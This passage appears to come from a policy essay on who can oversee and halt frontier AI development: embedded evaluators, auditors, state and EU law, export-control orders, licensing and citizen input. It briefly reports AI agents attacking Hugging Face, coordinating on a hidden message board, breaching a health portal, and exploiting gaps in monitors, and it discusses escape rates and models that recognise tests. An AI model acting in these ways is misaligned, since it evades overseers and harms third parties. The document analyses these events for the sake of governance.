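METR has much more freedom at Anthropic. Six of its employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. METR can describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals.

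Not every evaluator gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit at the lowest level, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out a conflict-of-interest rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

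Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, but nobody has seen how the new arrangement works when a finding threatens an important launch.

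METR's different terms at the two companies could also mislead the public. If METR reports more problems at Anthropic than at OpenAI, Anthropic may be less safe, or METR may have seen more of it. A company that gives assessors more access therefore risks its reputation more than a secretive rival does, which is a good argument for setting the same minimum terms for every developer.

### The White House Accord

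On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Even so, OpenAI cites it as a reason for the November assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

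Under the accord, the company still decides what to do about a dangerous model. Managers run the controls, the auditor examines them and the directors decide what to do about any weakness. The committee would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had one, or at Meta, where Zuckerberg could replace the committee's members.

The auditor adds more, because directors would no longer have to rely entirely on managers. Suppose managers pass on half of all serious warnings, and an auditor working separately catches and reports 30%. The directors would then hear about 65% of the warnings instead of 50%. But if the auditor sees only what the same managers choose to show, both will tend to miss the same warnings, and the gain could shrink to almost nothing. The disputes over Slack and approved staff matter so much because they affect how far the auditor depends on those managers.

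### What state laws require

State laws call for different kinds of openness. In a published safety policy, a company states what it intends to do, and in an incident report, it discloses what went wrong. An auditor checks what the company does against a standard. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have told the public in a policy that it used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning. It could have described the attack afterwards in an incident report. Only an audit had much chance of revealing before the attack that OpenAI was not running those monitors on its cybersecurity tests.

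California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model they release, though they don't have to use any. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

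SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the law never required it to report the attack.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

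Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should check AI developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That would have made certification valuable, but a company that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. Enrolment would have made bad auditors easier to trace, but it wouldn't have given any auditor access to a laboratory.

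Even annual audits may be too infrequent. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by early December GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. An auditor who visited once a year could miss several models. Annual visits suit things that change more slowly, such as a company's rules on who must tell the directors about an escape and whether staff follow them.

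### Would disclosure have told the directors?

Supporters of disclosure hope it will make up for what a board doesn't see. It can do this when someone in the company knows about a problem but the board hasn't been told. A legal deadline for reporting incidents makes managers decide in writing whether an incident is serious. A safety committee could ask for a copy of every report on the day it goes to the state. Employees can also compare a published policy with what they see at work, and complain when the two differ.

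Disclosure would have helped much less at OpenAI in early July 2026. The leaders who would have written a report on that month's compromise didn't know their agents shared a message board. Their report would have described a break-in and a repair, and would probably have reassured directors who read it. More public paperwork could even make a board's job harder, because Boeing's safety committee received plenty of reports and nobody connected them to one aircraft with four missing bolts.

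Companies also influence what outsiders publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the participating companies' most capable internal models and received private information about how the companies monitored them. METR could disclose non-public facts only with the relevant company's approval. That may be a reasonable condition for access to secret models, but a director at one company who read the report would learn only what the other companies were willing to reveal.

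Outsiders help most when they look for problems that nobody inside has found. METR and Redwood Research, with one researcher each, looked for such problems in a pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, at least one of which could have let agents act unmonitored. A year earlier, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but later found a way around those too, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

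Two outsiders needed only three weeks to find gaps in a monitoring system that OpenAI was already relying on. This is strong evidence that a board should not rely on managers' assurances alone about monitoring. OpenAI's own staff might have found the same gaps eventually, so the outsiders' contribution is hard to measure.

Short visits can also produce weak work. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

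### Who pays the assessor, and what counts as a pass?

An assessor who needs a company's permission for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay them. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. AI developers are obvious potential customers for Apollo's monitoring tool, Watcher. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a board shouldn't count it as an independent check.

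Financial auditors have faced the same difficulty for much longer, and they still sometimes fail badly despite detailed standards and legal duties. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion of its cash turned out not to exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance. An AI assessor who accepts a company's own selection of test logs would make a similar mistake.

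Another firm, KPMG, did better with less time. Wirecard's supervisory board hired it in October 2019, after journalists had alleged fraud. KPMG asked for original records, did not get all of them, and in April 2020 reported that it could not verify important parts of the business. The report did not prove the fraud, but it showed investors where to look. Apollo has the right to explain what it could not examine, so it might produce a similar report.

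EY had a definite question to answer, which was whether the cash existed, but AI assessors have no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI has argued that a useful evaluation report specifies which claim the test was meant to examine. That would help readers, but it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. An assessor can find that a monitor misses one attempted escape in ten, but someone else has to decide whether to keep running the model. If the only standard is the company's own policy, a careless company with a weak policy can pass easily.

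A public body could make assessors less dependent on companies by assigning them and paying them from a levy on developers. It would still need staff who could tell good assessors from bad ones, and those people are scarce. The assessors would also need a legal right of access, since a company could otherwise pay the levy and withhold its most worrying records.

### When someone must respond

EY's late refusal to approve Wirecard's accounts had consequences that no AI assessor's report yet has. It allowed lenders to call in about €2 billion of loans, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after announcing the refusal. EY had no power to close the company, but the lenders' contracts with Wirecard depended on EY's approval of the accounts.

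No comparable contract or law makes OpenAI stop work when METR or Apollo reports a problem. After the pilot review in the summer, OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their summary in October, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until they had. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

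Without waiting for a law, OpenAI's directors could require that a serious finding halt the affected training or testing until the SSC has read the assessor's full report and voted to resume. Managers would then have to persuade the committee that continuing was safe, and the committee could no longer claim to be unaware of the finding. But its members could still vote to resume the next day, and the assessors could only publish their objections in response.

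## Giving bodies outside the company the power to stop development

An assessor who can only publish objections needs someone else to act on them. An outside veto would let a public body, such as a regulator or a court, stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it, whether or not the company agreed. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, when it made Anthropic take its two newest models offline. It never publicly explained why, and it lifted the order less than three weeks later.

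An outside veto would help most with the fifth condition, that a decision to stop holds. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because the staff could have done the same work at Microsoft. A legal ban on a dangerous kind of model would also cover Microsoft, so staff couldn't continue the banned work by moving there. A veto would do much less for the first two conditions, because an agency can't stop a test it doesn't know about.

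### Who can stop work today

| Point | Who outside the company can stop work, and under what law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Courts, if a planned run would break existing law. American and EU law require no permit. | Someone has to sue over a model that doesn't exist yet |
| During training | Courts, under laws on public nuisance, unfair competition or charities | Outsiders rarely know what is happening in a run |
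| Before internal use | The same courts, and the US Commerce Department under export law | Export law reaches only staff who are foreign nationals |
| Before release | The same courts and department, and the European Commission under the EU's AI Act | The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, and its power covers only the EU market |

China is stricter about releases. Companies there must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, which reviews them before launch and can block them. The review mostly checks for forbidden content, and its main purpose isn't to prevent people from losing control of AI.

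### Europe's route to a market restriction

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The Commission may therefore know about a model before its training ends, but it can't forbid the training.

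Getting a model off the market would normally take four steps:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer safeguards that the Commission then makes binding.
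4. It requires the company to obey the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the Commission decides, the company can present its case, and it can challenge the decision afterwards in the EU's courts. If it disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no time limit for this process.

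As far as is publicly known, the Commission did not restrict any frontier model in its first four months with these powers. It may not be hearing about the worst incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks part of the reason may be uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report.

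The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the Commission probably could not have stopped that test. Even a successful restriction applies only within the regulator's territory. When Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline over privacy in March 2023, Italians lost access for about a month, but users elsewhere kept it. Losing European sales would hurt a company, so the threat may change its behaviour, but a ban on those sales would not protect Europeans from a model that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco.

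### Courts and attorneys general

California's lawsuit against OpenAI treats unsafe testing as a public nuisance, so the court could in principle go further and forbid certain tests until OpenAI secures them. The California Attorney General's Office argues that businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction before trial. A judge would then weigh the state's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Under a 1983 decision, if a public body is reasonably likely to win, the judge can presume that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant. OpenAI could try to rebut that presumption.

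In California, an order to stop doing something generally stays in force during an appeal, while an order to do something new generally does not. A short order to stop a test could therefore take effect sooner than a detailed order to build better monitoring. But a lawsuit is far too slow to stop a model that is already misbehaving. The state sued four months after the attack, and it has to prove its case with evidence that it says OpenAI is withholding.

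A separate lawsuit seeks to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs usually have a harder time than a state because they must show a harm particular to them, which is difficult when everyone shares the danger.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have extra leverage over OpenAI because a charity controls it. They can go to court if the company weakens its safety committee or the Foundation abandons its mission, but neither can order the company to halt a model. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation, including Anthropic, that abuses its powers. But dissolving a company over one risky training run is so drastic that the threat is hardly believable. The attorneys general would probably do more good by pressing OpenAI's committee to use the powers it already has.

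### The order that took Claude offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably sort customers by nationality, it switched both models off for all customers the same day.

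The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could help people find flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the government, which is that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capability should stop it first and argue about the technical merits later.

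Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. An analysis in Lawfare found this legal basis plausible on its face. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog disagreed, partly because the letter targeted the models themselves, whereas export law concerns the release of controlled technology. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Commerce had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them.

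As far as outsiders know, no board has stopped a frontier model so quickly against its company's wishes. The order easily met the fourth and fifth conditions. It is much less clear whether the officials understood what they were stopping. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes a criticism that the directive was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The order also restricted who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train the next one.

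### Licences, thresholds and the burden of proof

Two days before that order, Dario Amodei had asked for a similar power, though he had in mind something closer to an aviation regulator than an order sent by letter. He wanted mandatory tests for frontier models, like those for airplanes, and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026).

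By September, Amodei wanted to slow development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic bound itself only to admit the evaluators. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI employees. The letter can't bind their employers, though employers may find it awkward to ignore the people who build their models.

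On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, and OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. The table compares them with his September plan. It draws on the essays and on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which describes the five principles in full.

| Proposal | Who would decide | On what evidence | Who must prove the case | Does it bind its author? |
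|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies and democratic governments, then a wider group of states | Embedded evaluators' findings | Left open | Only the promise to admit evaluators |
| Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | A public authority, helped by licensed testers | Risk assessments, tests and audits, including before training and internal use | The authority, if it calls a risk unacceptable; in effect the company, if a model passes a capability level that carries set standards | No, though Anthropic has begun some steps voluntarily |
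| OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* | Left open | Perplexity and other tests, then proof that people can monitor the model | The developer | No |

One of Amodei's principles would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and would let a regulator extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, although smaller research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Both steps restrain development, but Anthropic can drop them whenever it likes.

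OpenAI's essay, by Altman and Brockman, sets a stricter burden of proof, under which a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its model passes a capability threshold. They also write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay specifies no first threshold, nobody to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI had been clearer about who decides three years earlier, in May 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that an international authority should inspect and restrict efforts above a certain capability.

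Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10, and a better model might score 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its score barely changed. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

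The amount of computing is easier to check and known before training starts, but it is a weak predictor of what a model will do, so any decision at that point rests on a forecast. Tests become informative during training, when a company has already spent part of the money and wants to finish.

When evidence is thin, the burden of proof often decides whether a model goes ahead. Suppose the law allows a model only if it tries to escape in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, and it makes no attempt in 1,000 test runs. That result is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as three in 1,000. The model could not yet go ahead if the company had to prove it safe, but it could if the regulator had to prove it dangerous. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% confident of meeting the standard, and even those would mean little if the model could tell it was being tested.

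For catastrophic risks, the burden of proof should fall on the company, which has the model, the logs and the staff to run the tests. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's audits and risk reports but doubts they would be effective, since a determined company could game them. Putting the burden on the company helps a little, because a useless report would then count against the company.

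Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would not require licensing each model, but somebody would still have to decide which models counted as superintelligent.

### What reactor licensing takes

Nuclear power is an example of prior approval. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a reactor's design and site before construction, and checks the finished plant before its owner may load fuel. The applicant has to show that the reactor is safe. Once a plant is operating, at least two resident inspectors work there. An AI regulator might similarly require developers to get approval for a training plan, allow inspections during the training run, and get further approvals before using the model internally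 and before releasing it.

In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 2,900 staff and a budget of a little under $1 billion, most of which it recovered in fees from the industry. With 94 operating reactors, it had about 30 people per reactor, though some of them worked on other things, such as radioactive materials in hospitals. At the same ratio, regulating 20 frontier models a year would take about 600 people. That is affordable, but it would be very difficult to find 600 people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a developer.

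Nuclear licensing is slow and expensive. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, although construction problems caused much of the delay. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million to prepare one application for design approval. An AI regulator would have to decide in weeks, whereas Vogtle's licence review took almost as long as the period from ChatGPT's launch to OpenAI's November essay.

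The safety record is good. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by a licensed American power reactor, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But a regulator with the power to stop a plant may be unwilling to use it. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, then let it run until February 2002. The inspection found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had delayed the shutdown largely to limit the cost to the owner. An outside regulator can fail the fourth condition for much the same reason as a board.

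Reactors are also easier to judge than AI systems. Engineers understand the physics, and a plant stays in one place for decades with much the same design. An AI regulator would have to license systems that their builders can't fully explain. That is a strong reason to expect less assurance than nuclear regulation provides, but it does little to justify letting the builders decide alone, since they don't fully understand the systems either.

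### Mistakes, capture and political misuse

The Fable order shows how badly a regulator can misjudge a technology. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down, because location-based blocking can't exclude a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office. A regulator with technical staff and published tests would avoid some errors like this. A mistaken restriction is also easier to reverse than a mistaken approval. Customers got Fable back within three weeks, but if a regulator approved a model that then escaped for good, nobody could undo the mistake.

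Large companies might also capture the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, that rules written for companies with many lawyers let the leading companies shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

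High thresholds partly solve this problem, since a start-up that never trains a frontier model would need no licence. But the leading developers could still shape the rules in their own favour. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry later blamed the disaster on collusion between regulators and the industry. Japan then set up a separate regulator. An AI agency should be separate from any department trying to help American AI win, and its experts should not depend on developers for their next jobs.

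I find political misuse the most worrying objection, because the June order looks a little like it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Forecast International describes "bad blood" between the company and officials. According to Masnick (2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the government about the jailbreak. None of this proves that officials acted from spite, but nobody can rule it out, because they published neither the order nor their reasons. A president could use the same power to punish a company that refused a military contract.

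Amodei wants any blocking power to follow a clear procedure. That should include written reasons, a fixed time limit and a quick appeal to a judge, with sensitive details kept secret where necessary. These protections would not stop a determined president from abusing the power, but they would make the abuse visible. Refusing to create a proper agency would not remove the danger of abuse, since the Commerce Department acted without one.

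### Delay, China and the president

A veto would also delay benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 62 million people die each year. If AI could prevent one death in a hundred, a 90-day delay to all of its benefits would lead to about 150,000 deaths. The delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of killing all 8 billion people by more than about one in 50,000. Christiano puts the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year, so the delay would have to remove only a tiny part of that risk. However, the deaths from repeated delays would add up, and a delay would save nobody if the company wasted it. Amodei's waiting period should lead to fewer deaths than this, because it restricts only the use of a model to build better ones.

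The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait slowed American progress by the full 90 days and China's not at all, two such waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would help protect the lead if they worked. China might also agree to limits of its own, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. A national veto can still prevent a catastrophe caused by an American company, but not one caused by a Chinese company, and it could make the latter more likely if it pushed research abroad.

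President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His executive order of June 2026 asked developers for voluntary access to their models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block* reported that the order did not require developers to seek approval. The White House Accord is voluntary too. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto a licensing bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Unless he changes his mind, a federal licensing law looks unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029. Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research well before then.

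### One veto or several

A single federal agency could gather scarce experts in one place and give developers one clear answer. It would also be a single point of failure if a president captured it, Congress underfunded it or its experts shared the industry's blind spots. If several bodies each had a veto, a dangerous model would go ahead only if all of them failed to stop it. But they would also stop more safe models by mistake, as would directors with individual vetoes.

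The existing vetoes overlap little. The Commission can examine a model on sale in Europe but not a test in California, while a Californian judge has jurisdiction over the test but no technical staff. State powers matter more while the president opposes federal limits, so it is risky to concede preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework of June 2026 specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds and assessors it depended on. Enacting preemption first would remove existing vetoes before their replacement exists. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

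Several bodies should be able to impose a short stop, but a longer one should require further approval. An agency or a state attorney general might halt a run for 14 days on its own authority, then have to convince a judge that the danger justified an extension. If the agency showed a serious warning sign, such as AI agents leaving a test environment, the judge could shift the burden of proof to the company. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its order against Anthropic in court by 26 June, several days before it dropped the controls without comment.

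## Giving the public and employees a part in oversight

Regulators and judges can stop a company from outside, but they are still a few people deciding for everyone, and they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory. Employees usually see the first warning signs, but often cannot safely report them to anyone except their managers.

### Legitimacy and detection

There are two arguments for involving more people, and Landemore makes both in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The argument from legitimacy is that people whom a risk could kill should have a say in whether to take it, even if the directors would have made the same choice without them. The argument from detection is that more kinds of people notice more kinds of failure. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a public question and make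 recommendations.

Surveys can show whether people want a say and how much risk they would accept, though no experiment can prove that they have a right to one. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites polling in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans called AI regulation urgent. In another survey, Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or the industry to handle it. These findings are a good reason to take the decision away from companies, but many of these people might be content with a competent inspector and not want to sit on a panel themselves.

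To compare how well expert panels and more varied panels detect dangers, researchers could mix the logs of real incidents with harmless ones, show them to both kinds of panel, and count the dangers and false alarms each reported. Nobody seems to have published such a test for frontier AI.

The two arguments also support including different people. A safety researcher at OpenAI might well spot a deceptive model in a test log, which a bus driver would be unlikely to do. But the researcher has no special right to decide how much danger other people should live with, and the bus driver has as good a claim as anyone to be consulted about human extinction.

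### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta already has an outside body that can overrule some of its decisions. The company, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal had damaged public trust, and the board began work in 2020, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Facebook chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other early members. The board had 21 members in December 2025, according to the blog Mr Branding (2025). Its members have included academics, journalists and campaigners.

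Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given. That money covers the board's work through 2027. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Meta had not yet provided all the money for 2028, while it and the board discussed the board's future.

The Oversight Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post. All its case decisions are binding, including rapid ones for emergencies, according to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and the company must respond to these recommendations but need not adopt them. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

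The Oversight Board's annual report for 2024 gives its recommendations a success rate of 74%, but this includes those still in progress and those Meta says it already follows. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two.

The board still rules against Meta. In September 2026 it ordered the removal of two AI-made videos, one of which attributed invented remarks about refugees to a Scottish politician, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). In October the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta's handling of elections in a public statement. According to Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026), one of its complaints was that Meta had never published the measures of effectiveness the board requested after Brazil's 2022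 election.

Stopping a dangerous model is harder than judging posts. Anyone can see a harmful post and complain, but outsiders can't appeal against a test they don't know about. Removing a post late also still does some good. The Scottish politician said the fake video had caused serious distress, and taking it down at least prevented more people from seeing it. But no ruling could take down a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

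The board also depends on Meta for information. Facebook told the board that cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment, affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that it covered millions of users, based on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. Although the board had binding powers and its own money, it needed an employee and a newspaper to learn the programme's scale.

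According to Quartz, Meta's Oversight Board has tried to start working with AI companies, but this would require changes to its legal documents that Meta has not moved ahead with. Its members have useful experience of questioning a reluctant company, though they would need technical staff to question one about a training run.

### Consulting the public about AI

Several AI companies have asked ordinary people what they want from AI. The table draws mainly on Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme.

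| Exercise | Who took part | Method | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Small-group discussion online | Opinions on harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposing rules for a chatbot and voting on them online | A set of principles and a test model |
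| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Grants to develop ways of consulting the public | Prototypes |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people from several countries each time | Discussion | Opinions on chatbots' transparency and use of data |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Conversations with an AI interviewer, all in one week | Accounts of how people use AI and hope to use it |

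The 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came closest to changing a model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. They trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other and did about as well in language and mathematics.

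Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. One comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a thousand strangers can write workable rules. It provides little evidence about whether the public can find faults, because the participants only chose values.

None of these exercises seems to have given participants power over a company's decision. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. But Anthropic could end the public's influence whenever it chose, and a small team at the company, with input from Claude and some outside experts, wrote the constitution it published in January 2026.

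No citizens' assembly on catastrophic risk from AI appears to have finished its work by early December 2026. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to give assemblies a place in international talks, and in September it was still working out how to run local ones. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly but had chosen climate as its first subject.

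Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global assembly to help slow AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that most companies and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but only if they could trust their rivals to slow down too. Evaluators can't provide that trust if the company they are judging invites them in and sets the standards. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more credible, but its members could not inspect a data centre in China or California themselves, so its findings would be only as reliable as the information inspectors provided.

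An assembly's influence depends heavily on what the authorities promise to do with its advice. In 2018, Ireland's government held a referendum on an assembly's recommendation to legalise abortion, and voters approved it. France's climate convention sent the government 149 proposals in 2020. Ministers and parliament dropped or weakened many of them, and the convention's members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

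### Employees as a source of warnings

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. This put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. His refusal therefore changed how the company treats people who leave, but no delay of a model has been publicly linked to his warnings about the technology.

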